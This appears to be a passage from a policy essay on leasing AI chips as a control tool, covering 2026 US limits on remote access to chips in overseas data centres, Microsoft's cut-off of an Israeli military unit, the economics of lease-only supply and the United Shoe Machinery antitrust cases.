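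The new control appears not to cover data centres in the United States. BIS describes it as a restriction on overseas data centres, and Tan explains that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap. For now, a Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia might turn to an American cloud provider instead. That would be closer to RAND's proposal than the foreign rentals were, and it would put the customer within easier reach of American intelligence agencies.

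### How many chips the threshold allows

In January 2026, BIS (2026) named Nvidia's H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. Dividing the 12 million threshold by 21,000 gives about 571, so a customer would need at least 572 H200s to exceed it. *BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre company Introl, gives the chip's speed as 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, in which case a customer would need 758 chips.

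Blackwell chips are faster, so fewer are needed to cross the threshold. The think tank IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, and that for each H200 exported, the United States loses B200s with 1.7 times that chip's performance. Those figures imply that one B200 has about 2.3 times the performance of an H200, for a TPP of roughly 36,000. A customer would then cross the threshold with about 330 B200s, which would take five of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 racks at 72 Blackwell chips each.

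The table applies the same estimate to the rentals that Tan describes. The last column shows how long each would take to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's order, if the chips ran continuously at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed.

| Rental | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the threshold (about 330 B200s) | 12 million | 1 | 10.6 years |
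| INF Tech, 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 | 1.5 years |
| Tencent, if it used all 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 | 86 days |

INF Tech's cluster is thus about seven times the limit. Even if the estimate for Blackwell is too high and each chip is no faster than an H200, the cluster would still be three times the limit. Its Indonesian host would need a licence to keep supplying INF Tech after February.

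The threshold is low compared with what frontier training requires. A customer just below it would need more than a decade for a run that Tencent's cluster could finish in under three months. Splitting the work between unconnected providers would help only a little, because matching Tencent's capacity would take about 45 sites, each just under the limit. The rule will apply to many rentals too small to train a frontier model but large enough to adapt one or serve it to users. BIS intended this, since its stated aim covers running advanced models as well as training them.

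### The first weeks of the rule

Suppliers reacted before any deadline for existing rentals had passed. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's findings, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or cancelled by early December. Nvidia had told its partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had paused related loans. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba warned the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad.

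These effects do not all come from the restriction on remote access. The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers chips sent there to be at high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. A delivery to Malaysia may therefore have been halted because of a fear of smuggling, a Chinese tenant or both. The figures also mostly cover new business, and we won't know until February how many running clusters will close.

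Nvidia had already put pressure on buyers itself. In early November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that the company had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Nvidia could make this demand without keeping ownership of its chips because the providers wanted to buy more and had few other suppliers that could meet their needs.

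SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to adapt by training more of their models inside China and using foreign data centres to run the finished ones. This would hinder them if Chinese chips are slower or scarcer, but it would also leave foreign providers with less control over training.

### Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli military unit

All of these controls concern where a customer comes from. In a rarer case, Microsoft withdrew service from an Israeli military unit in September 2025 because of what the unit was doing.

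In August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit kept much of the material in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company had faced months of employee protests over its work for the Israeli military, and it hired an outside law firm to investigate.

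On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including that the Israeli defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled some subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services that the unit used, but left other services in place, including its cybersecurity work for Israel.

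Microsoft learned of the use from journalists, not from its own monitoring. An earlier review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, and the company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. In the later investigation, it did not read the unit's files because of its privacy commitments to customers, and relied instead on its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages between staff. Those records were enough to confirm the journalists' specific allegation.

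The customer also had time to prepare. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, several weeks before the cut-off, and that intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped its own services from contributing to the surveillance, as its terms promised, but the surveillance itself probably continued. The case is a limited guide to AI chips because it mainly concerned storage, and a customer can move stored data more easily than it can find thousands of scarce processors.

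### What made the leverage real

Providers could cut a customer off because they held the chips, and Microsoft did so. This power was of little use to Washington in Indonesia or Japan, where the chips were held by foreign companies that had no instruction to cut anyone off. Washington did control the supply of future chips, which gives it leverage over a data centre whether the centre rents out its machines or uses them itself. A government with that control gains little from a lease-only policy at the chip designer, except perhaps a right to recover machines, as long as buyers expect to need more chips and cannot get good ones elsewhere.

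Contract length mattered most for providers acting voluntarily. A provider with monthly customers can decline to renew with almost no legal risk, while one with a seven-year contract needs a breach or a change in the law to stop supplying. Providers could write suspension rights into their long contracts, much as United reserved the right to end a lease if the customer broke any condition. Microsoft already had a term that let it disable services before a contract expired.

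Providers could act only on conduct they could detect. To enforce a ceiling on Chinese rentals, a provider needs to know only who its customers are and how many chips they rent. That information would not show that an approved customer was training a model to design weapons, so if the November rule succeeded, that would be weak evidence that rental can prevent dangerous uses of AI. To prevent such uses, providers would need methods such as the workload classification described earlier, and a reason to use them on paying customers.

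Before November 2026 most providers had no such reason. A legal duty gives them one, and because it also binds competitors, a provider that turns a customer away does not hand the business to a rival. Unit 8200 reportedly had another large cloud to go to. A cut-off hurts a customer badly only when other suppliers also refuse it or when there are no other large suppliers. Regulation can make other suppliers refuse. A dominant lessor would benefit from having no large competitors, so it would have commercial reasons to want that, unrelated to safety.

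## Why would a firm with market power rather lease than sell?

A firm that sells long-lasting machines has to compete with the machines it has already sold. Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, argued that this competition can stop even a monopolist from charging a monopoly price, and that the firm can solve the problem by leasing. Later economists added other commercial motives for leasing, some of which benefit customers, while others raise prices or keep out rivals. A chip supplier that adopted lease-only supply for safety would still gain the same commercial advantages.

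### Competing with past sales

Suppose only one firm sells a machine that never wears out. If it first sells at a high price to the customers who value the machine most, they won't need another, and the firm can then earn more by cutting its price for everyone else. But those first customers can foresee the cut, so they refuse the high price and wait. According to the Coase conjecture, a firm that can change its price quickly will therefore have to charge roughly the cost of production from the start.

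A lessor avoids this problem because its best customers pay every month and so stay in the market. If the firm lowered the rent to attract others, it would soon have to accept the lower rent from everybody.

Bulow (1982), in *Durable-Goods Monopolists*, put the argument into a two-period model. In its simplest version, machines cost nothing to make, last both periods without wearing out and are worthless afterwards. Income in the second period counts as much as income in the first. In each period customers will pay a rent of r = 1 − Q per machine, where Q is the number of machines in use. A lessor earns Q(1 − Q) per period, which is highest when Q is 0.5, so it collects 0.25 in each period and 0.50 in total.

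A seller would like to match this by selling 0.5 machines at 1.00 each, the value of two periods' rent. In the second period, however, it could earn an extra 0.0625 by selling another 0.25 machines at 0.25 each. This would halve the value of the machines already sold, but the customers who bought them would bear that loss. A lessor that added the same 0.25 machines would collect a rent of 0.25 on all 0.75 machines, earning about 0.19 instead of 0.25, so it keeps the rent unchanged.

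Customers who expect the price cut will pay less at the start. The lecture notes *Durable Good Monopoly* work backwards to find the seller's best plan. If the firm has sold q₁ machines in the first period, it will sell (1 − q₁)/2 more in the second, at a price of (1 − q₁)/2. The last customer to buy in the first period will therefore pay 1 − q₁ for that period's use, plus (1 − q₁)/2 for the machine's value afterwards. Total profit is 1.5q₁(1 − q₁) + (1 − q₁)²/4, which is highest when q₁ is 0.4.

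| | Leasing | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| First period: machines in use | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| First period: price | Rent of 0.50 | Sale at 0.90 |
| Second period: machines in use | 0.5 | 0.7, of which 0.3 are new |
| Second period: price | Rent of 0.50 | Sale at 0.30 |
| Supplier's total profit | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Customers' total benefit after paying | 0.25 | 0.325 |

The firm earns a tenth less profit by selling than by leasing. When it sells, customers have fewer machines in the first period but more over the two periods together, and they keep more of the benefit.

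Instead of leasing, a firm could reassure its customers by promising refunds if the price falls, committing to a production schedule or making machines that wear out sooner, as the Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023) explains. In Bulow's model, a seller that could commit to never cutting its price would earn 0.50, the same as a lessor. Waldman's *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets* (2004) suggests that firms can often make such promises believable through contracts or reputation, and that Coase's exact problem is therefore uncommon in practice.

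Waldman expects the problem to be more common with new products, because contracts about future research are much harder to write. A new model lowers the value of the machines already in use. A seller can ignore that loss once buyers have paid, so it may launch new models more often than it would have promised to at the start. A lessor still owns the old machines and has to weigh their lost rent against the new model's earnings.

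### Second-hand machines, metering, finance and service

A firm may also refuse to sell so that it can control what happens to its old machines. The economist Peter Swan argued in 1980 that a monopolist had no reason to suppress the second-hand market, because the first buyer pays more for a machine it can resell. Waldman disagrees, arguing that for most products no number of old machines can fully replace a new one, so cheap old machines limit what customers will pay for new ones.

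For example, a customer might be willing to pay $100 a month for a new machine and $70 for an old one. If old machines were available at $10, the customer would gain $60 by taking one, so the supplier could charge no more than $40 for a new machine. A supplier that leased every machine could scrap the old ones as they came back and charge $100. It would lose only the $10 that another customer would have paid for the old machine. That customer would go without, which Waldman counts as a loss to society with no offsetting benefit.

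The supplier could instead sell its machines and promise to buy them back for scrap. But when the time came, it would rather keep the money. A lessor already owns the old machines, so it does not have to pay for them.

Leasing also helps a supplier charge different customers different prices. Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1990), in *The Leasing Monopolist*, imagine a profitable boot manufacturer and a struggling sandal maker who need the same machine. Suppose the boot manufacturer would pay 100 and the sandal maker 30. If a seller charged them those prices, the sandal maker would soon be buying machines at 30 and reselling them to the boot manufacturer. A lessor can forbid the resale and collect 130. If heavy users will generally pay more, it can also attach a meter and charge by use. Such pricing does not always harm customers. A supplier limited to one price would choose 100, and the sandal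 maker would get no machine.

Other motives for leasing have little to do with monopoly. A large supplier may be able to borrow more cheaply than its customers, so it can let them pay rent over time instead of the full price upfront. Tax can also favour leasing. A loss-making start-up cannot immediately use the tax deduction for buying a $40,000 chip, but a profitable lessor can. At the American corporate rate of 21%, the full deduction is worth $8,400, and the lessor can pass on part of that saving as lower rent.

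Leasing may also improve service. A firm that charges for each repair can earn more by fixing a fault badly, whereas a lessor paid according to use loses income while the machine is idle. Customers who cannot judge a machine before they try it may prefer a lease because they can stop renewing it if they are disappointed. Leasing can also keep owners from hiding faults that buyers of used machines don't know about. If all used machines go back to the manufacturer, owners have no reason to hide the faults.

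Finance, tax and service explain why a supplier would offer leases, but a supplier with only these motives could also sell to anyone who preferred to own. Wiley and colleagues answer that a supplier may offer only leases because no customer wants to buy. Waldman finds this unconvincing because lease-only policies are rare and the well-known firms that used them, United Shoe, IBM and Xerox, all had considerable market power.

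### Can a supplier use leases to shut out rivals?

In 1956 Aaron Director and Edward Levi of the University of Chicago challenged the idea that a monopolist could profit by making customers sign contracts that exclude its rivals. They reasoned that a monopolist can already charge customers as much as its product is worth to them, so it has to compensate them if it also wants them to give up the chance of a cheaper supplier. This is often called the single-monopoly-profit argument.

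In an example from Wiley and colleagues, a monopolist can charge 20 for a machine in the first period, but a rival will arrive in the second and bring the price down to 10. With short leases, the monopolist collects 20 and then 10. If it sells the machine outright, customers will pay at most 30, because they know that the second period's use will be worth only 10. They will also pay at most 30 for a lease covering both periods, however the monopolist divides the payments. If it demanded 20 in each period, a customer would do better to wait for the rival.

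With Bulow's demand curve, compensating customers for monopoly pricing would cost the monopolist more than it would earn. Customers would gain 0.5 per period if competition brought the rent down to cost, which is zero, but they gain only 0.125 at the monopoly rent of 0.5. They would therefore require 0.375 to accept monopoly for another period, while the monopolist would earn only 0.25 from it. The difference of 0.125 is the benefit lost by customers who do without a machine at the higher price.

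Two models have since shown how exclusion could be profitable. In the first, by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton (1987), the existing supplier uses an exit charge to take money from a future rival. Suppose a customer values a machine at $100 and the existing supplier can provide it for $50. A rival may appear whose cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100. Without a contract, half the time the rival is cheaper and wins the sale at about $50. The rest of the time the existing supplier charges $100. The customer and the existing supplier each gain $25 on average.

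Now the existing supplier offers the machine for $75, with an exit charge of $50 if the customer buys elsewhere. The customer still gains $25, so it has no reason to refuse. A rival can charge at most $25, because a customer who switches must also pay the exit charge. Rivals with costs between $25 and $50 stay out even though their costs are lower than the existing supplier's. If a rival with costs below $25 enters, the existing supplier collects $50 without supplying a machine. Its average profit rises from $25 to $31.25 at the rival's expense.

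An exit charge's effect on rivals depends on its size. The supplier would lose $25 of profit if the customer left, so a $25 charge would keep out only rivals with higher costs than the supplier's. *The Design and Duration of Contracts* (Masten and Snyder, 1989) explains that compensation for lost profit encourages customers to switch exactly when the newcomer has lower costs. Such compensation can also protect a supplier that has invested in equipment for one customer.

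Masten and Snyder doubt that the larger charge would survive in practice. If a rival with costs of $40 appeared, all three parties could gain by cancelling the contract and sharing the $10 saving. American courts also refuse to enforce a charge far above any reasonable estimate of the loss, although a lawsuit costs money. And if several equally efficient rivals competed for the customer, they would have no spare profit to lose to the exit charge. A search of federal cases found only five reported decisions in which somebody claimed that exit charges or similar pricing had excluded an efficient rival.

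Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that allowing renegotiation alone defeats Aghion and Bolton's scheme. They found that the excessive charges return when the model also includes investment by the supplier, provided that the rival has market power and the parties can observe the supplier's costs but cannot prove them in court.

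In the second model, the monopolist can keep a rival out without an exit charge. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) considers a monopolist with 100 customers and a rival that needs at least 15 of them to cover its costs. If 86 customers promise to buy only from the monopolist, the rival will stay away. A customer that expects the others to sign gains nothing by refusing, because there will be no rival to buy from, so it will sign for almost nothing. Yet all the customers would be better off if everyone refused.

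This outcome depends on what customers expect, and they might equally expect everyone to refuse. The monopolist can improve its chances by approaching them one at a time. In another example, it needs 90 of 100 customers to sign, and exclusion would earn it 10 per customer and cost each customer 14. Fully compensating 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would gain. But suppose it has already paid 70 customers and needs 20 of the remaining 30. It would pay those 20 customers 280 to secure another 300 in profit. Ten of the 30 therefore know that refusing would change nothing, so they sign for free. The monopolist then needs only ten of the remaining 20, so none of them can stop the scheme alone and they sign for free too. The earlier customers can also foresee this, so the monopolist may not have to pay anyone.

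Exclusion of this kind is less likely if buyers can talk to each other, and it fails if a rival can survive with a single buyer. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), in a reply also titled *Naked Exclusion*, accept that the Chicago argument normally holds and that exclusion is profitable only under limited conditions. Landeo and Spier (2009) tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Naked Exclusion*. Communication between buyers reduced exclusion when the seller had to make everyone the same offer. Letting the seller offer different terms to buyers who could communicate made exclusion more likely.

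Both models concern contract terms that a seller could also use. A short lease without such terms makes switching easier, because the customer can return the machine at the end of the month and has no money tied up in it. It may even encourage rivals to enter. Wiley and colleagues cite research showing that a lessor hesitates to fight a newcomer by cutting prices, because lower prices would reduce the value of its own fleet. A firm that expects competition may therefore prefer to sell.

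A long lease with a high exit charge makes it harder for a rival to win customers. If customers sign ten-year leases at evenly spread dates, only a tenth become free each year. A rival that needs 15% of the customers cannot find enough in its first year unless it pays some to leave early. With one-year leases, all of them would be free within 12 months.

Lease length is also a clue to the supplier's motive. Coase's solution works best with short leases, because a supplier that has fixed its rents for ten years can put many more machines on the market without losing income until the leases end. United Shoe's leases originally ran for 17 years. Masten and Snyder (*United States versus United Shoe Machinery Corporation*, 1993) and Waldman therefore conclude that Coase's problem does not explain United Shoe's leases, though they disagree about what does.

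### Do these motives fit AI chips?

Coase's argument applies to machines that keep their value, and AI chips keep only part of theirs. They can run for many years, but newer chips soon do the same work more cheaply. RAND assumed that chips are replaced every three or four years, yet six-year-old A100s remain in use. The two are compatible if developers train new models on the latest chips and move the older ones to less demanding work.

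The chips' owners have also disagreed about how long the chips stay useful. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. The same month, Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, which reduced its expected depreciation for 2025 by about $2.9 billion. These lifespans are estimates, and a longer one raises reported profit.

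Resale values are just as hard to predict. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that nobody would take the company's Hopper chips even for free once its newer Blackwell chips were shipping in volume. Yet in 2026 the H200, a Hopper chip, was still valuable enough for the US to use its export licences in negotiations with China. Nvidia has proposed guaranteeing that leased chips will keep at least 25% of their original value. A chip that fell to that level over five years would lose about 24% of its remaining value each year. If lenders want protection against a steeper fall, they must think one is possible.

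Obsolescence reduces the advantage of leasing in Bulow's model. If the model is changed so that an old machine does only half as much work in the second period as a new one, the seller's best profit rises from 0.45 to about 0.485, while the lessor still earns 0.50. The advantage of leasing falls from 10% of the lessor's profit to about 3%. If the machine were worthless after one period, the advantage would disappear.

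Growing demand weakens Coase's argument further. Wiley and colleagues point out that a seller has no reason to cut its price after serving its best customers if equally keen customers keep arriving. Scarce supply has a similar effect, because customers do not expect a manufacturer that cannot fill its existing orders to start selling large numbers of chips cheaply. Google, for instance, has been selling only the TPUs it can spare. If each extra chip costs more to make than the last, as can happen when factories are full, the supplier has even less room to cut prices.

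Coase's argument also assumes many small customers, whereas a few cloud companies buy a large share of AI chips. *Durable Good Monopoly* includes a case with only two customers. Suppose one would pay 50 per period and the other 20. A lessor that charges everyone the same rent does best at 50, and earns 100 from the large customer over two periods. A seller can charge the large customer 100 at once and then sell to the small one for 20, making 120, so selling is more profitable than leasing. The large customer gains nothing by waiting because the seller will not lower its price until that customer has bought. But the example gives the supplier all the bargaining power, and a real cloud company could negotiate or design its own chip.

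Fast progress makes leasing risky for the supplier as well. Wiley and colleagues recount that in 1964 IBM's treasurer suggested refusing to rent out the company's System/360 computers, so that customers would bear the risk of obsolescence. IBM rejected the idea because of competition. By the 1970s computers were improving so quickly that the company turned towards selling to avoid being left with outdated rental machines. If Nvidia leased every chip, each new generation would reduce the rent it could charge for older ones. It would also have to wait years for income it now receives on delivery, or borrow against the rents.

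Nvidia's value guarantee would shift a little of this risk back to the company. Like the buy-back promise Coase described, it would give Nvidia a financial reason to protect the resale price of older chips. Nvidia could gain some of the benefit Coase saw in leasing while continuing to sell.

Control of the second-hand market is a stronger motive for leasing chips that remain useful for six years. While chips are scarce, a lessor would probably keep renting out old ones instead of scrapping them, but it could raise their rent so that fewer customers chose them over new chips. A firm that had sold the chips could not do this. A chip designer that leased directly could also meter use and charge heavy users more, whereas cloud companies set those charges today.

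Exclusion would be harder in a market where a few large customers can each support a rival. Masten and Snyder's 1989 article describes how ITT Grinnell, which made pipe systems for nuclear plants, depended on one supplier for a type of shock absorber. Grinnell agreed to pay up to $294,000 of another company's development costs and to buy at least $9 million of that company's products. It signed long contracts with the existing supplier only after the newcomer fell behind schedule. Google and Amazon have gone further by designing their own chips, and Meta is a large outside customer for Google's TPUs.

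Smaller cloud companies and AI developers are more like the scattered customers in *Naked Exclusion*, particularly if they fear losing their place in the queue for scarce chips. Nvidia has reportedly pressed foreign cloud companies to limit their Chinese business, and it could use the same pressure to discourage them from buying a rival's chips.

Nvidia would currently gain little from Coase's solution and would take on a lot of risk. That could change if demand stopped growing while chips stayed useful for longer. Each new chip would then compete with millions already sold, and a switch to leasing, even for safety reasons, would gradually protect Nvidia from that competition.

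## How did United Shoe's lease-only system come to be held unlawful?

The United Shoe Machinery Corporation leased out its main machines for more than fifty years before a court ruled that the leases had helped it to monopolise the market. Seven makers of shoe machinery merged to form the company in 1899. They had already been leasing their machines, as others in the industry had done since the Civil War. The government lost its first case against the merger in 1913. That decision did not address the leases, which the Supreme Court first ruled on in 1918.

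### The patent defence of 1918

United's leases then ran for 17 years. Some barred a manufacturer from using United's machines on shoes that a competitor's machine had already worked on. If a customer broke one lease, United could cancel all the others. The government asked the courts to break up the company and cancel the leases.

The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hold the leases unlawful, by four votes to three. United held patents on its machines, and the Court reasoned that because a patent owner may stop everyone else from using an invention, the owner may also let people use it on conditions. United could bind its customers to such conditions because it leased the machines and kept title to them. It would have lost that legal power by selling them.

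The justices also accepted that manufacturers had signed the leases willingly. Other companies sold competing machines, and leasing helped firms that had little capital. One manufacturer, which made 5,000 pairs of shoes a day, testified that it could not have grown as it had if it had needed to buy its equipment. The government argued that the clauses did more harm when a dominant company used them. The Court set this argument aside because it agreed with the trial judges that United had no illegal dominance. It therefore did not decide how the clauses should be judged if a lessor did have monopoly power.

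### Seven clauses struck down in 1922

Congress had meanwhile passed the Clayton Act of 1914, whose section 3 restricts leases that keep customers from using a competitor's goods. The government sued United under that section, and in *United States of America vs. United Shoe Machinery Company* (1920) the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri barred the company from using a long list of clauses. The Supreme Court affirmed the decree in 1922. Wiley and colleagues reproduce the Supreme Court's grouping of the clauses into seven types.

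| Clause | What it meant for the shoe manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Restricted use | It could not use United's machines on shoes if a rival's machine had done certain other steps |
| Exclusive use | If it used a rival's machine for lasting (shaping the upper over a wooden form), United could take back all its lasting machines |
| Supplies | It had to buy nails, tacks and similar materials for the machines from United |
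| Patented insole | It could make United's patented insole only for shoes sewn on other United machines |
| Additional machinery | If it needed more machines for certain work, it had to lease them from United or risk losing those it had |
| Factory output | It owed United a royalty even on shoes that a rival's machine had worked on |
| Discriminatory royalty | It paid up to 10% more for fastenings unless it kept the leased machines off shoes that rivals' machines had lasted or sewn |

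The factory-output clause could make a manufacturer pay twice for one step. Under one lease, the manufacturer owed United half a cent for every pair of shoes whose upper was pulled into position by machine, no matter who had made the machine. If the manufacturer rented that machine from a rival, it paid the rival as well.

None of the seven clauses expressly forbade a manufacturer to use a competitor's machines, but the Supreme Court held them unlawful because that was their practical effect. United argued that customers could choose a lease without the restrictions. That lease required such a large initial payment that, according to the trial court, no manufacturer ever chose it. The Supreme Court did not accept it as a justification.

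The 1920 decree also stopped United from cancelling all of a customer's leases because of a breach of one. But the courts left the lease-only policy and the full-capacity clause in place, and the trial court held that even a 17-year term was lawful. United then offered seven-year leases, but settled on ten years because the manufacturers' representatives preferred that.

### The findings of 1953

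The government sued again in December 1947, and the case came before Judge Wyzanski in the federal district court in Massachusetts. The hearings took 121 days and filled more than 14,000 pages of transcript. Wyzanski hired Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist, as his law clerk to help with the economics.

Wyzanski first had to define the market. Manufacturers made shoes by at least 18 main processes, which used different machines but competed with one another, so he treated nearly all shoe machinery as a single market. He left out only dry-thread sewing machines, which many other industries used and United did not make.

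Much of the evidence on market share came from United's own reports on its competitors' machines. United's employees needed access to factories to look after its machines, and when they saw a rival's machine there, they reported who had made it, what it did and on what terms the factory had obtained it. United held about 76,000 of these reports and sent copies to its patent and research departments.

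In May 1947 these reports showed 115,787 United machines in American shoe factories and 28,374 from other makers, which gave United a share of 80%. As a check, Wyzanski picked 45 manufacturers from a trade directory by the first letter of their names, and the government took their evidence. United's share in their 55 factories was 73%. Because a simple count gives a marking machine the same weight as a complicated lasting machine, he also considered revenues and the importance of each type. He concluded that United supplied between 75% and 95% of current demand, and probably about 85%. Its one strong rival, Compo, roughly equalled it in machinery for cementing soles, a newer process.

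United leased machines to about 90% of all shoe factories. It offered 178 types of machine only for lease, 42 only for sale and 122 either way. The lease-only machines included those that earned the most revenue and mattered most to manufacturers.

### How the lease terms worked together

Each new lease committed the customer for ten years, and its full-capacity clause required the customer to use United's machine for all the work the machine could do. In practice, United enforced the clause only against customers who used competing machines. A manufacturer that went back to doing the work by hand, or stopped doing it, was not in breach.

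The government gave 90 examples, dating from 1927 to 1948, of United relying on this clause, the return charges or similar terms. Between 1931 and 1935 the shoe company Florsheim wanted to replace five United machines with competitors' models, but United held Florsheim to its leases. In 1936 United billed Unity Shoemakers for using competing machines, then credited the money once those machines were gone.

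A customer that ended a lease early had to pay a charge, which United calculated under a plan adopted in 1935. For example, a customer might have five years left on the lease of a heel-seat drilling machine at $5 a month. If it replaced the machine with another United machine, it paid the ordinary return charge of $35. If it chose a rival's machine, it also owed 25% of the remaining $300 in rent, or $75, for a total of $110. In both cases the customer also paid for transport and for broken or missing parts.

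United used a different formula for machines it rented by the pair of shoes. The customer owed half the minimum monthly payments for the rest of the lease, counting only eight months of each year. For a wood-heel attaching machine with a $6 monthly minimum and five years left, the customer owed $120, which was half of 40 payments, plus a $75 return charge.

| Machine with five years of its lease left | Replaced by another United machine | Replaced by a rival's machine |
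|---|---|---|
| Heel-seat drilling machine | $35 | $110 |
| Wood-heel attaching machine | $75 | $195 |

To win over the owner of a factory with the drilling machine, a rival therefore had to beat United's offer by $75, or 15 months' rent.

The right of deduction fund reduced the burden of these charges, especially for customers that stayed. United credited each customer with a percentage of its payments, 4% from 1939, which the customer could put towards return charges. The drilling machine generated 20 cents of credit a month, or $24 over ten years, which was less than its own $35 return charge. But customers could use credit from one machine for any other United machine in the factory. A wood-heel attaching machine working on 10,000 pairs a month, roughly its full capacity, would generate $486 over ten years against a return charge of $75. A factory full of United machines could therefore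 pay little or nothing when its leases ended. A factory that switched could put its credit towards the exit charge, but would have less left for its other machines. Wyzanski thought that the fund discouraged switching only mildly.

United also repaired its leased machines without charging separately, so few customers needed an outside mechanic and almost no large independent repair companies existed. A rival selling a complicated machine therefore had to provide a repair service as well, which foreign manufacturers had found a serious obstacle. The arrangement was also unfair to some customers, because well-run factories near a service centre helped pay for the frequent repairs at distant, badly run ones.

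Because United refused to sell its machines, no second-hand market in them could develop. Competitors also could not buy one to take it apart, copy its unpatented features or try out improvements. United spent about $350,000 over eleven years on used machines, mostly of its own make, and apparently neither used nor resold them.

Suppose a factory with five years left on a United lease wanted to try a rival's machine. The full-capacity clause prevented it from moving some of its work to that machine. United might permit a trial, but perhaps not for long enough to judge a complicated machine. If the factory then decided to switch, it had to pay the exit charge, use up credit and find someone to repair its new machine. Wyzanski considered some of these obstacles important by themselves, but insisted on judging their combined effect.

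Wyzanski also found that United earned lower returns on the machines that faced competition. In 1935 Compo brought out a wood-heel attaching machine at a quarter of a cent per pair, and United cut its own charge from half a cent to match it the same year. The number of Compo machines in use fell from 82 in 1936 to six in 1945, and in 1946 United raised its charge to three-eighths of a cent. United never charged less than Compo. He found no case in which United had knowingly set a rent too low to recover the cost of making and servicing a machine.

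### Why lawful-looking conduct broke the law

Wyzanski wrote that few monopolies could have produced a record so free of predatory practices. United charged every customer the same rates for the same machine and repaired its machines promptly and well. Its overall profit of about 10% after tax was normal for makers of durable equipment. The average shoe manufacturer spent less than 2% of the wholesale price of its shoes on machines and service. Almost no manufacturers complained, though Wyzanski could not tell whether they were satisfied or afraid to testify.

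The law of monopoly had become stricter by then. In 1945 Judge Learned Hand had ruled against the aluminium producer Alcoa without relying on any immoral or coercive practice. Under his approach, a company with an overwhelming market share breaks section 2 of the Sherman Act unless it shows that it owes its position entirely to causes such as superior skill, better products or patents. Under a second test, from the Supreme Court's 1948 *Griffith* decision, a company breaks section 2 if it has the power to exclude competition and has used it or intends to.

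Wyzanski found United liable under both. He would have preferred to rule more narrowly that leases on these terms from a company with an overwhelming market share were an unreasonable restraint of trade under section 1, but he felt that the decisions of 1918 and 1922 prevented him.

He traced United's power to three main sources: the original merger, the quality of its machines and service, and its leases. The Supreme Court had approved the merger and nobody could object to the quality, which left the leases. Other honourable companies might use similar terms, but United's success did not depend only on merit if the terms also kept rivals out. A better drilling machine unavoidably takes customers away from worse ones, but a $75 penalty for choosing a competitor's drilling machine takes customers away from the competitor even when its machine is better.

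United argued that only a dominant company could afford first-rate research in such a small market. It employed 572 people in research and spent about $4.3 million on it in the year to February 1950. Wyzanski replied that it was for Congress, "not for private interests", to determine whether a monopoly was advantageous and to set the conditions on which it could operate. He added that without strong competitors, nobody can objectively measure a monopolist's performance.

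He also thought United had failed to prove its claim. Three companies might have done the research just as well, and half of United's current models were at least 28 years old. Compo, with a smaller laboratory, had found a practical way to cement soles after United had considered and rejected the process.

The same kind of lease was lawful where United did not dominate. United rented a dust-removal machine to leather tanneries on similar terms, for $80 a month, and did not sell it. Wyzanski dismissed the charge concerning tanning machinery because the government had not shown that United had market power in that market.

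### What the 1953 decree changed

The decree allowed United to keep leasing, but only if it also sold the same types of machine and removed the terms that discouraged switching.

| Subject | United's practice | Requirement of the decree |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | 178 types of machine on lease only | Offer for sale every type that it leases, and do not make leasing substantially more attractive than buying |
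| Length of lease | Ten years, then five-year renewals | Five years at most |
| Early return | Higher charge for switching to a rival | Allowed after one year, for at most three months' rent, whatever machine replaces it |
| Charge at the end of the lease | On nearly every type of machine | None |
| Full-capacity clause | In the standard lease | Banned |
| Payment by the pair | Often with a monthly minimum | Allowed, without a minimum |
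| Deduction fund | Credit usable across a factory's United machines | Banned |
| Repair | Included in the rent | Separate charge after the first 30 days, at the same rates for leased and sold machines |
| Spare parts | Leases required customers to buy them from United | Available to anyone on the same terms |
| Used machines | United bought some back | Only for experiments or similar purposes, up to $25,000 a year |
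| Patents | No general offer of licences | A licence for nearly any applicant, at a reasonable royalty |

Under the new terms, a customer could end the $5 drilling lease early for at most $15, plus transport and parts, instead of $110. United had to draw up a plan for ending its existing leases and letting customers buy or re-lease the machines they had. It could not refuse to lease or sell to a customer without good cause, which it had to prove if the customer went to court. Wyzanski also ordered United to give up its tack, nail and eyelet businesses, where its power over machinery had given it control of the market.

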